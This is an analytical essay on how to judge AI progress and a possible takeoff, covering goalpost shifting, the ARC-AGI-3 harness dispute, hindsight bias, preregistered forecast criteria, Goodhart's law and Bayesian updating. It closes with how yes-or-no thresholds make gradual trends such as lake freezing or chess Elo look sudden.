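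Someone who chose the criterion after seeing Astra's result could have concluded either that it was more efficient than people or that it was less efficient. It was more efficient in actions than most of the people who finished, but almost certainly less efficient in energy, which is Nadin's criterion. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, although this is a price and not a measure of electricity. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

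Old tests remain useful for judging acceleration even if they turned out not to measure intelligence. AI took about five years to do well on the first version, about one year on the second and about six months on the third. This is only weak evidence that progress sped up, because there are just three intervals, they end at different levels of success, and AI companies focused far more on the later versions than on the first.

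### Whether Astra scored 63% or 99.9%

Astra's two scores come from two versions of the harness, the software through which a model takes the test. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses the company's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long histories.

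This disagreement began before Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 7.8% with the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed that score to the missing features. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

A harness that discards the model's reasoning after every move may understate what the model can do, since a person taking the test remembers her reasoning from one move to the next. But if each company chooses its own conditions after a bad score, nobody can compare the results. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them, which is better than replacing one with the other.

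People did not always keep the labels when they repeated the scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread, including through The Next Web's own earlier coverage. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter and the lower one from the standard harness. With both models in the standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard harness. People who used the 99.9% to argue that Astra was AGI were therefore relying on one score, from the more favourable of two set-ups, on a benchmark whose makers denied that it could prove a model was AGI.

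### Drift in the other direction

Claims like this one come from requiring too little. The oldest name for this mistake is the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with understanding because it sounds like someone who understands. It is named after the chatbot that some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators took for a person. In the earlier formula, fluent conversation is a test with a high f, but people treat f as low because until recently only humans could hold a conversation.

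Hernández-Orallo gives the example of a version of the Turing test held at the Royal Society in London in 2014. He calls the publicity preposterous because the results were not significantly different from those of earlier contests, or even from ELIZA's fifty years before. The Yale Review suggests that the design of chatbots adds to the effect. Nobody would give an intelligence test to a library, but a program that calls itself "I" seems like a person.

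People can also lower a standard for good practical reasons and then forget that they did. Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, describes this happening in machine translation. Early researchers held their programs to the standard of human translators and measured how far they fell short of 100% accuracy, because a mistake in an intelligence report could cause a political crisis. By 2017 most people used machine translation to get the gist of a web page, and were in effect measuring how much better it was than having no translation.

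Adnan Darwiche called the change of criterion "enabling and positive", because it gave people useful products and showed that machines could do some tasks passably without the understanding that researchers had thought necessary. But he objected when people concluded from it that machines had met the original standard. The programs he described are now nine years old, so his low opinion of them is little guide to today's programs. His point about method still holds, and we could check it by giving current systems the tests that the early researchers used.

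Lowering a standard can make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose a translation program gets slightly better every year in a hundred languages, and its makers count a language as solved at 95% accuracy. If they lower the threshold to 80%, dozens of languages may become "solved" in the same week, although the software has not changed.

The same can happen to a definition. Mitchell mentions attempts to redefine "full self-driving" after companies failed to deliver it by 2020. The psychologist Gary Marcus accuses Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, of redefining AGI. Legg had said that AGI was not far off, and explained that he meant better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus says the two of them had discussed the term differently in public a year earlier, and calls the change a subtle redefinition that "dramatically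 moves the goal posts".

Marcus's accusation has the same form as the one people make against AI's critics, and it needs the same evidence. He would have to show what Legg accepted before, that the new definition is easier to meet, and that Legg had no good reason to prefer it. "Typical" human performance is a lower bar than expert performance, but it may be closer to what most people mean when they compare AI with humans, so the change could be a clarification.

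### How to check a revision

A reason for changing the criterion is more credible if it was available before the result. Schank had objected to brute-force chess before Deep Blue won its match, and Chollet had set out his case against single-task tests long before o3, so neither can have invented the objection to escape those results. A reason found only afterwards can still be good. Nobody suspected that the skin-cancer network was relying on rulers until someone looked at how it worked. But a late reason needs more independent support.

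That support usually comes from predicting other failures. If GPT-4 had memorised old programming problems, it should have done worse on new ones, and it did. Researchers at Apple ran a similar check by adding irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. One problem asked how many kiwis Oliver had picked, and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. In 2025 every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. A critic who says only that a model "doesn't really understand", and can't name anything it will therefore get wrong, has not given a reason that anyone can check. If a newer model solves the altered problems, the critic can't go on using that failure against it.

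A reason for changing the criterion should apply to people as well as AI. Teachers discount the mark of a pupil who has seen the exam paper beforehand, so it is fair to discount a model's score for the same reason. It would be unfair to hold the kiwi problems against AI without also giving them to people, who may be distracted by the smaller fruit too. Chollet's argument meets this standard because it counts a skill as evidence of intelligence only if the player had to learn it, whether the player is a person or a program. This rule credits a person who learned chess but not a chess program, and it would also discount a person who was reading out moves from a hidden computer.

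Finally, the critic should set the new criterion before anyone tries the next system. ARC Prize now has two labelled harnesses, so it can't choose between them once it knows how a new model did. It says it is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement for its next benchmark, but until it turns those into a test, it can't fairly count them against a model. Anyone who proposes a test should also write down how often they think a system without the ability would pass it, because they will want to change that estimate afterwards.

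## The case for stating in advance what would count as a takeoff

Someone who fears that her judgement of AI will drift can write down, before she knows the outcome, what she would count as evidence for or against a takeoff. The argument for such advance criteria has five premises:

1. Judgements about AI progress drift because people choose or remember their criteria after they know what happened.
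2. A written criterion fixes the comparison.
3. People can name observations now that will still be informative later.
4. Someone without a stake in the answer can measure them.
5. People will honour what they wrote.

### Memory after the outcome

The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Students read a short passage about an 1814 war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some did not learn how the war ended. Each of the others read one of four endings, only one of which was true. All of them then estimated from the passage how likely each ending had been. Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38% chance, compared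 with 21% among those who did not know the outcome.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who knew an outcome to answer as if they did not. They tried but could not undo the effect, and still gave the outcome too high a probability. He and Ruth Beyth also asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. Afterwards, if people thought an event had occurred, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

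Hindsight bias makes people think they saw an event coming, so they miss the surprise that would have shown them their expectations were wrong. Someone who wrongly remembers having expected AI progress to double in speed has no reason to revise her view of what comes next. The bias therefore matters here, even though the worry about AI is that people will not recognise an acceleration at all.

Reactions to METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic show how hard it is to judge people's memories of what they expected. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he was not surprised by the report and that people who changed their forecasts because of it should have done so months earlier. He may well be right, since he points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks before the report. But people can also feel that they knew something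 all along when they did not, so his earlier writing is better evidence of what he expected than his recollection.

The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that the group's most aggressive forecast from August gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November. They now infer a speed-up of that size from METR's figures. Because they had published the August forecast, they could not persuade themselves that they had expected this speed-up.

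### What registration changed in clinical trials

Medical researchers have tried, on a large scale, to define success in advance. A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure, and a team that chooses its main outcome after seeing the data can usually find something that improved. Trial registration requires the team to name that outcome publicly in advance.

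In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials in advance, only two (8%) did.

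Registration may not have caused the whole drop. Routine treatment of heart disease improved over the same decades, so new drugs had less benefit to add. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If their researchers had been free to present that outcome as the main result, the success rate could have stayed close to the old one.

A one-sentence prediction leaves more open than it seems to. Suppose someone predicted in 2025 that progress at a leading AI company would double in speed by the end of 2026. METR's best estimate from Anthropic's own index is a 1.9-fold speedup. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The forecaster could call her prediction right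 or wrong by choosing the analysis afterwards.

Clinical trial researchers specify in advance how they will analyze their data as well as which outcome they will measure. A forecaster can do the same by naming the models, the starting year and the type of trend line she will use. She will not think of everything, but she cannot later change the choices she has recorded to suit the result.

She may also write down a poor criterion. She can replace it while the outcome is still unknown, as long as she dates the change and gives her reasons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) did this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, when they stopped relying on METR's time horizon alone to forecast when AI could replace a company's programmers. They explained that nobody knew what time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be.

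### Measures that stop measuring

The third premise is the most vulnerable, because a good measure of AI progress today may be a bad one by the time it matters. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge this in the title of METR's November update, which describes AI research abilities as "getting harder to measure". Saturation is part of the problem, and harder tests can postpone it, but they do not stop people from working to raise the score itself.

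The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law and is usually shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A benchmark score and research ability rise together as long as companies raise the score by building more capable models. If they train models on problems that resemble the benchmark, the score can rise while research ability stays the same.

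Companies can also be hard to compare because some tune their models to benchmarks more than others. According to Bot Mutiny, one of METR's two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is that Anthropic does this less than other developers.

A forecaster can reduce the problem by measuring the resources needed to reach a fixed level of ability, rather than tracking the highest level reached. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. For example, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, at predicting text had fallen 700-fold by 2026. This measure has no maximum score, so it can't saturate the way a benchmark does.

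People can still work on making training cheaper for its own sake, and progress on small models may not match progress on large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that puts progress at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year for leading models. A fixed, old target therefore protects better against saturation than against Goodhart's law. It helps to choose several measures that no single kind of tuning could improve at once, such as training cost, scores on secret problems and the judgement of outside researchers on open-ended work.

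### Blaming something else for a failed prediction

Even a sound measurement may not settle the question. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because every prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the circumstances. When a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't determine whether the hypothesis or one of these assumptions was wrong, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

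Suppose a forecaster predicts that a takeoff will make public models improve twice as fast by the end of 2027. If they don't, she can say that the companies kept their best models to themselves or paused training for safety reasons. If they do, a sceptic can say that the companies bought more chips or tuned their models to the tests. Each of these explanations might be true. In 2026 OpenAI did pause some of its training, and METR's finding did depend on unreleased models.

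Astronomers correctly attributed oddities in Uranus's orbit to an unseen planet, Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier, one of those who predicted Neptune, later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein eventually explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

A forecaster can't remove her auxiliary assumptions, but she can list them beforehand and say how to check each one. Lifland and colleagues, for example, state that their November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. METR was able to check the sceptic's explanation about chips, and The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. An excuse that nobody listed beforehand needs the same independent support as any other late reason for changing a criterion.

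A commenter on the LessWrong post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* doubts that early observations are informative at all. On this view, a takeoff might begin only when AI can increase an ability that people can hardly increase in themselves, such as forming good theories from very few experiments. Until then, returns to human research would be weak evidence of what will follow. If the first AI systems that can replace researchers did not start a takeoff, this would show only that they were not capable enough, and the next ones might be.

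The post's writer replies that early in a takeoff, AI systems may work much like a large human workforce, especially while people still manage them. If returns are too low for that workforce to speed up progress, the first stage of compounding is less likely. This answer works well for a gradual takeoff but poorly for the sudden kind the commenter has in mind. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff should accept that neither slow progress nor a modest acceleration this year is much evidence about whether it will happen.

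### Judges without a stake

METR is the obvious candidate for a judge without a stake, since it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it depends on their cooperation. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give METR access to their models and let it use them for free. For the November report, Anthropic also decided what the public could see, while it was preparing to sell its shares to the public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, but not what that material was.

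Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that this frustrated critics, some of whom had already questioned whether METR could act as a check on a company it relies on for access. It adds that the arrangement gives METR far less independence than bank examiners have. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

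The best reply is that METR has published findings that Anthropic would not have welcomed. In May, METR (2026) found that the research and development section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it gave little evidence about overall risk. KSL reports that METR later compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration under way.

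Researchers can also have a stake in being proved right. Mother Jones quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra among the most alarmed voices in AI safety. But Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which is some evidence that the finding did not just reflect their expectations.

Some judges don't need a company's permission, since anyone can test a public model, and Epoch AI publishes its scores. But public scores would have missed much of what METR found at Anthropic, so a judge relying on them would have been more independent than METR but less well informed. People on both sides of the argument want better data. Cotra has called for far more concrete evidence, and of higher quality. Naam, who thinks the forecasts are exaggerated, complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

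### Whether people keep to what they wrote

Clinical trials provide discouraging evidence about the fifth premise. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked the outcomes reported for every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 against those the researchers had specified beforehand. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, the trial researchers correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and added more than five outcomes per trial without disclosing that they were new. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters.

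All of this happened despite registration, so writing a criterion down does not ensure that people will keep to it. But Goldacre's team could find the switches only because the researchers had left a public record. Readers don't have to trust a forecaster as much if somebody else compares her advance criteria with her later claims. That comparison also has to reach readers, and 35 of the letters went unpublished.

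Someone who states a criterion for AI usually has fewer rules to follow than a medical researcher, and a company that sets its own threshold also has a commercial reason to reinterpret it. But a forecaster can put her reputation at risk by publishing numbers. Lifland and colleagues accepted that METR's finding was unexpected under their model and looked for reasons why the model was wrong. They also forecast an earlier arrival for an AI researcher so good that a company would prefer it to its entire human research staff. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November all of them thought it likely in 2027.

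This was a weak test of whether they would honour a prediction, because the surprise favoured the rapid takeoff the group is known for predicting. A result that suggested a much slower takeoff would have tested them better.

### What an observation should do to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a takeoff within three years at 20%. She decides to watch for a sustained doubling of research speed at a leading AI company. She thinks she would have a 70% chance of seeing one if a takeoff is coming and a 10% chance if it is not. In 100 such cases, she should expect the following numbers.

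| | Sees a doubling | Sees none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff coming | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| No takeoff coming | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

If she sees a doubling, she is in one of 22 cases, and a takeoff is coming in 14 of them. Her probability should rise to 14/22, or 0.64. If she sees none, it should fall to 6/78, or 0.08. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the two new probabilities average back to the old one:

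0.22 × 0.64 + 0.78 × 0.08 ≈ 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20.

This holds whatever numbers she chooses, because if she expected her probability to rise on average after looking, it should already be higher.

A sceptic might also start at 20% but dismiss a doubling because companies can speed up for many ordinary reasons. If seeing a doubling would leave his probability at 20%, not seeing one must leave it there too, so he can't treat the missing doubling as a sign that no takeoff is coming. If seeing one would raise his probability only slightly, say to 25%, then not seeing one can lower it only slightly, to about 19% given the same 22% chance of a doubling.

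The same limit applies to someone who is convinced that a takeoff is coming. If an expected doubling didn't happen and she would keep her probability unchanged by saying that the companies are hiding their progress, she can't count a doubling as evidence for a takeoff.

The example's 0.1 chance of seeing the sign without a takeoff is probably too low if the sign is a doubling in the pace of capability gains. On Epoch AI's estimate, the record ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI did little of the research. One such change in less than five years suggests that these changes are fairly common without a takeoff. If the chance is 0.3, seeing a doubling raises the probability of a takeoff only to 0.37, and seeing none lowers it to 0.10.

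She could make the observation more informative by requiring evidence that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. That would rule out a change like the one in 2024, but it would also make her criterion harder to measure, as METR's wide uncertainty about AI's share shows.

### Published lists of evidence

Several researchers have already said what would change their minds. The LessWrong post mentioned above is about a takeoff driven by software alone. Its central quantity is the return to research effort, r, which must be greater than 1 for software alone to sustain an acceleration. Davidson and Houlden estimated r at 1.2.

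The writer says the most direct sign would be shorter doubling times for progress in AI research and development. But if a company doubles its research output while also buying more chips, the chips may explain the gain. The writer would therefore see strong evidence in progress that kept accelerating after the supply of chips neared its limit, or in a randomised trial showing that the gains from added labour compound. If companies with fewer chips kept up by having better researchers, that would be medium-strength evidence. Large speed-ups from automated programmers would be weaker evidence, because the writer expects judgement about what to research to be the main constraint once AI does the rest.

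Other items on the list concern bottlenecks. If universities with only a few chips keep making important discoveries, a lack of computing power is less likely to hold back automated researchers. If major new designs keep arriving at steady intervals, ideas may not be getting much harder to find. The writer considers this last kind of evidence relatively weak, because it provides little information about ideas that nobody has looked for yet.

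According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a trial would be very valuable because existing estimates of r rest on poorly measured inputs. For instance, researchers who count papers in one field miss ideas that came from another.

#### AI Futures' markers

In their August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI for coding. They used three markers: the time horizon, revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. They preferred coding uplift because it is easier to say how much uplift an AI that met this condition would provide.

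Their simplest method assumes that the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace the programmers. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, AI could replace the programmers in the middle of 2028.

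The forecast's weak point is its starting uplift of 2. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4 in an April survey, which was probably too high. Lowering the starting value to 1.2 would add almost a year to the forecast.

In an earlier comment under *Q1 2026 timelines update*, one reader says they would shorten their forecasts if the time horizon were very obviously growing faster than exponentially. They would also do so if AI coding revenue seemed likely to exceed the combined income of all software engineers soon.

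#### The strength of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model, this happens if

a + b × c > 1.

Here c is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms become 1% more efficient, and b is the percentage by which the pace of algorithmic improvement rises when AI becomes 1% more capable. The direct effect of 1% more efficient algorithms on that pace is a, which is lower when new ideas are harder to find. The sum has to exceed 1 because efficiency grows at an increasing percentage rate only if the pace of improvement rises by a larger percentage than efficiency does.

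With invented values of a = 0.4, b = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the sum is 0.8, and growth slows unless the company adds people or chips. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and b rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and growth speeds up by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining when each additional point on the ECI, their measure of capability, raises research productivity by 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual rise since coding agents appeared is 9% per point. If the ECI grows by 15 points a year, a 15% rise per point compounds to about an eightfold annual increase in productivity, and a 9% rise to less than a fourfold one. They conclude that AI is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but that the effect has been getting stronger. The 9% estimate relies on AI engineers' own reports of how much faster they work, so it has the same weakness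 as other self-reported figures.

METR's later finding is consistent with this. AI can double the speed of progress at a company whose feedback loop is still below the threshold, but that acceleration would fade if the company stopped adding researchers and chips. The two results are also not fully independent, because Tom Cunningham works at METR, which helped fund the paper.

The paper gives two reasons why even a real acceleration might mislead someone watching for a takeoff. AI may be good at improving only some parts of the process. If software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, and then the rapid growth ends. AI may also get rapidly better at writing algorithms but not much better at other valuable work, so a forecaster who watches only revenue could miss an acceleration inside the companies.

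#### Acceleration or level

The lists mix observations about how fast AI is speeding up, observations about how capable it is, and conditions that would make an acceleration more likely.

| Source | Observation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* | Doubling times in AI research get shorter | Acceleration, from any cause |
| | Progress still accelerates when chips are scarce | Acceleration, probably from labour |
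| | Automated programmers give a large speed-up | Level |
| | A trial finds compounding returns to labour | Condition |
| | Universities with few chips keep making discoveries | Condition |
| Lifland and colleagues, August | Time horizon reaches a given length | Level |
| | Revenue reaches a given amount | Level |
| | Coding uplift reaches 20 | Level |
| *Q1 2026 timelines update*, comment | Time horizon grows faster than exponentially | Acceleration |
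| Cunningham and colleagues | Research productivity rises 15% per ECI point | Condition |
| | Algorithmic efficiency grows faster each year | Acceleration |
| | AI produces a larger share of technical advances | Level |

Coding uplift is the hardest to classify. It describes how useful AI is at one moment, but it is also a speed, so a rising uplift means that programming is accelerating. It is weaker evidence about AI research as a whole, where experiments and human decisions may still cause delays. Revenue can also mislead, because Todd found that the total can grow faster merely because the fastest-growing company makes up more of it.

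Observing that AI has reached a certain level can help someone watching for a takeoff. If a takeoff requires AI to do much of the research, then an uplift of 20 is closer to what has to happen than a slight bend in a benchmark trend. But steady progress would eventually reach any of these levels, so they are informative only if they arrive earlier than steady progress would predict. A forecast that names a level therefore needs a date to be of much use.

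### What to write down

A good criterion specifies a quantity, an instrument, a threshold, a date, a judge and an observation that would count against a takeoff. The table turns the vague expectation that AI progress will soon be much faster into one that someone else could check.

| Part | What a forecaster might write in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The rise in the record ECI score among publicly released models |
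| Instrument | Epoch AI's published scores, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150 |
| Threshold | At least 28 points in twelve months, twice the yearly rate since September 2024 |
| Date | From 1 January to 31 December 2027, using the scores published on 31 January 2028 |
| Judge | A named person who expects the opposite result |
| Observation against | A rise of less than 18 points |

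Most of these details would have mattered in November. A person who had written only that progress would double could now argue about whether 1.9 is enough, whether to judge by Anthropic's index or by everyone's models, and whether the years before October 2025 were unusually slow. The forecaster gives up that last argument by naming the period since September 2024 as her baseline, even if that period turns out to have been a poor choice.

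Her criterion still has gaps. The ECI can't show whether AI caused a speed-up, and it leaves out unreleased models, so she needs a second criterion based on an inside assessment like METR's. She should also say how she will treat the result if the companies pause training for several months, for example by not counting it either way. She should write down, beside the threshold, the probability of reaching it if a takeoff is under way and the probability if one isn't, since those two numbers determine how much the result should change her belief.

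People who set criteria in advance most easily leave out what would count against a takeoff. The LessWrong list consists of things that would make a rapid takeoff seem more likely, and by the arithmetic above, the absence of each should make it seem less likely. But most of the items have no date, so nobody can say when to conclude that they have failed to appear. The only guide is that the writer expects the evidence to be reasonably decisive by 2030.

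## What happens when a gradual trend is turned into a yes-or-no threshold

A forecaster who writes down "at least 28 points in twelve months" turns a continuous quantity into a yes-or-no question. Most advance criteria do this because a threshold is easy to judge. But people see a trend differently when they get it as a series of yes-or-no answers. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues measured this difference using records of winter weather.

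The idea came partly from a lake in Princeton, New Jersey. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the project, describes how Grace Liu, then an undergraduate, noticed that the lake had not frozen over for several years in a row. Princeton had escaped the floods, wildfires and droughts that make climate change obvious elsewhere, but residents minded that they could no longer skate.

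### The lake and the thermometer

In the main experiment, 799 people read about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and skating on the local lake. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a graph of whether the lake froze completely each winter. The researchers paired graphs with matching correlations, so that both showed an equally clear trend. At a correlation of 0.47, for example, the lake's chance of freezing fell in a straight line from about 90% to about 10%, while the average temperature rose by a little less than twice the usual scatter of single winters around the trend.

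People who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, against 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a modest difference of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), although only the other group had seen temperatures.

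Liu and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 440 people. To test whether people had missed the trend among the scattered temperatures, they drew a trend line through the points in another experiment with 301 people. People still gave the lake graph higher ratings. In a study with 247 people and records from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 for the lake graph and 6.7 for the temperature graph. The researchers had picked the lakes with the clearest trends, but the effect had also appeared with weak trends in the first experiment.

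Even when the two graphs show equally clear trends, the trends aren't necessarily equally serious, because the lake graph shows what the warming did to the town, while people looking at temperatures have to guess. There is also no correct rating of the impact, so the experiments can't show which group judged it better. As a partial check, 200 people saw yes-or-no graphs labelled either "froze" and "did not freeze" or "above 29 °F" and "below 29 °F". The wording mattered when the trend was unclear, but it made little difference when the trend was clear, so sadness about lost skating probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

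### A break that was not in the data

The researchers suspected that yes-or-no data make a gradual change look sudden. They asked another 398 people whether they could see a changepoint, defined as a point that departs markedly from the usual pattern. In the lake group, 73% said yes, compared with 56% in the temperature group, although the researchers had generated both kinds of graph with a constant rate of change. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year of the supposed break.

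People who saw a break rated the impact of climate change about one point higher than people who didn't. This fits the idea that an apparent break makes a trend seem more serious, though people alarmed by the graph might also have been readier to report a break. The definition of a break was loose enough that some people may have counted a single odd winter, which could explain why so many saw a break in the temperatures, so the gap between the two groups is better evidence than either percentage.

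To explain the illusion, Liu and colleagues built a statistical model that treats each year in turn as a possible break and calculates how well the data fit one pattern before that year and another after it. For temperatures, the pattern is an average with some scatter around it. A few warm winters may be ordinary scatter, so the model gives many years a similar probability of being the break. For the lake, the pattern is only a chance of freezing, with no separate allowance for scatter. A run of winters without ice therefore looks more like a change in that chance, and the model identifies only a few years as likely breaks. When the researchers set the temperature scatter in the model below its real level, the model identified fewer likely breaks for temperatures too.

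The model has an important limit, which a small example makes clear. Suppose a lake freezes in nine of its first ten winters and one of the next ten, the exceptions being the ninth and twelfth. Three explanations give this exact sequence very different or very similar probabilities:

| Chance of freezing | Probability of the sequence |
|---|---|
| 50% throughout | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 90% for ten winters, then 10% | about 1 in 670 |
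| Steady fall from 97.5% to 2.5% | about 1 in 840 |

The record shows beyond reasonable doubt that something changed, but it offers very little evidence about whether the change was sudden. The researchers' model assumes a single break and estimates when it most likely happened, without considering a steady fall as an alternative. It can therefore explain why people agree on a year, but not why they prefer a break to a steady fall.

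Formal tests can make the opposite error on yes-or-no data and miss real breaks. *Tractable Algorithms for Changepoint Detection in Player Performance Metrics* (2025), a study of sports statistics, reports simulations in which a shift of three percentage points in a success rate was hard to detect, especially in the shorter series of 800 results. Each yes or no carries little information because it leaves out how close the result was to the threshold.

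### Where the lesson for AI differs

Liu and colleagues recommend thresholds to counter indifference. They write that we should define a clear limit for unacceptable conditions rather than warn the frog that its water is slowly warming. Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, defended the method to Grist, saying, "We are not hoodwinking people." Both graphs are accurate, but the lake graph left more people believing in a sudden change that had not happened.

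Making a gradual change look sudden may be acceptable if the aim is for people to take warming seriously. But it is unacceptable for someone who wants to know whether AI is accelerating, because she is trying to find out whether the change was sudden.

A threshold also has to be in the right place to prevent indifference. The researchers set the lake's chance of freezing at 50% in the middle of the record, so it froze in some winters and not in others. In a colder town with the same warming, the lake might freeze every winter for eighty years, and its graph would show no change. A criterion that AI is nowhere near meeting has the same problem. The answer is "not yet" every year, which encourages the indifference that the threshold was supposed to prevent.

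No published study seems to have tested whether the effect occurs with data about AI. It might be stronger there, because a lake can freeze again after a mild winter, but once a machine has beaten the world chess champion, later machines usually can too. The record then changes from all noes to all yeses, which is a real break, although the underlying progress may have been smooth. People also learn about AI results one at a time, whereas the participants saw eighty years of data at once. Liu and colleagues name this as a limitation and say that researchers still need to find out whether yes-or-no data slow people's adjustment to a new normal.

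A researcher could cheaply repeat the climate experiments with AI scores. One group would see the best system's score each quarter, and the other would see whether that score had passed a fixed mark, with the correlations matched as before. Both groups would then say whether progress had sped up. If some records contained a real acceleration and others did not, the results would show which format leads to more correct answers, which the climate experiments could not show.

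### Seven years of steady progress

The illusion does not depend on psychology alone. On the Elo scale, which ranks chess players, the probability that a player wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, leaving draws aside. Suppose a machine starts 800 points below a human champion and gains exactly 200 points a year.

| Year | Rating difference | Games won | Change over the year (percentage points) |
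|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1% | – |
| 1 | −600 | 3% | +2 |
| 2 | −400 | 9% | +6 |
| 3 | −200 | 24% | +15 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | +26 |
| 5 | +200 | 76% | +26 |
| 6 | +400 | 91% | +15 |
| 7 | +600 | 97% | +6 |

Someone who watches ten games at the start has a 90% chance of seeing the machine lose them all, and a 73% chance if she watches another ten a year later. Two years of work seem to have achieved nothing. Then, within four years, the machine goes from winning one game in ten to winning nine. She would think progress accelerated until about year 4 and then slowed down, even though the machine was improving at a steady rate throughout.

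A stricter pass mark shortens the time the machine takes to go from failing to passing. If it must win most games in a 25-game match, it has about a 0.2% chance of passing in year 3, 50% in year 4 and 99.8% in year 5. The champion does go from safe to beaten in two years, and anyone whose job depends on which of them is better has good reason to care about the machine overtaking him. But the speed of that change isn't evidence that the machine began to improve faster.

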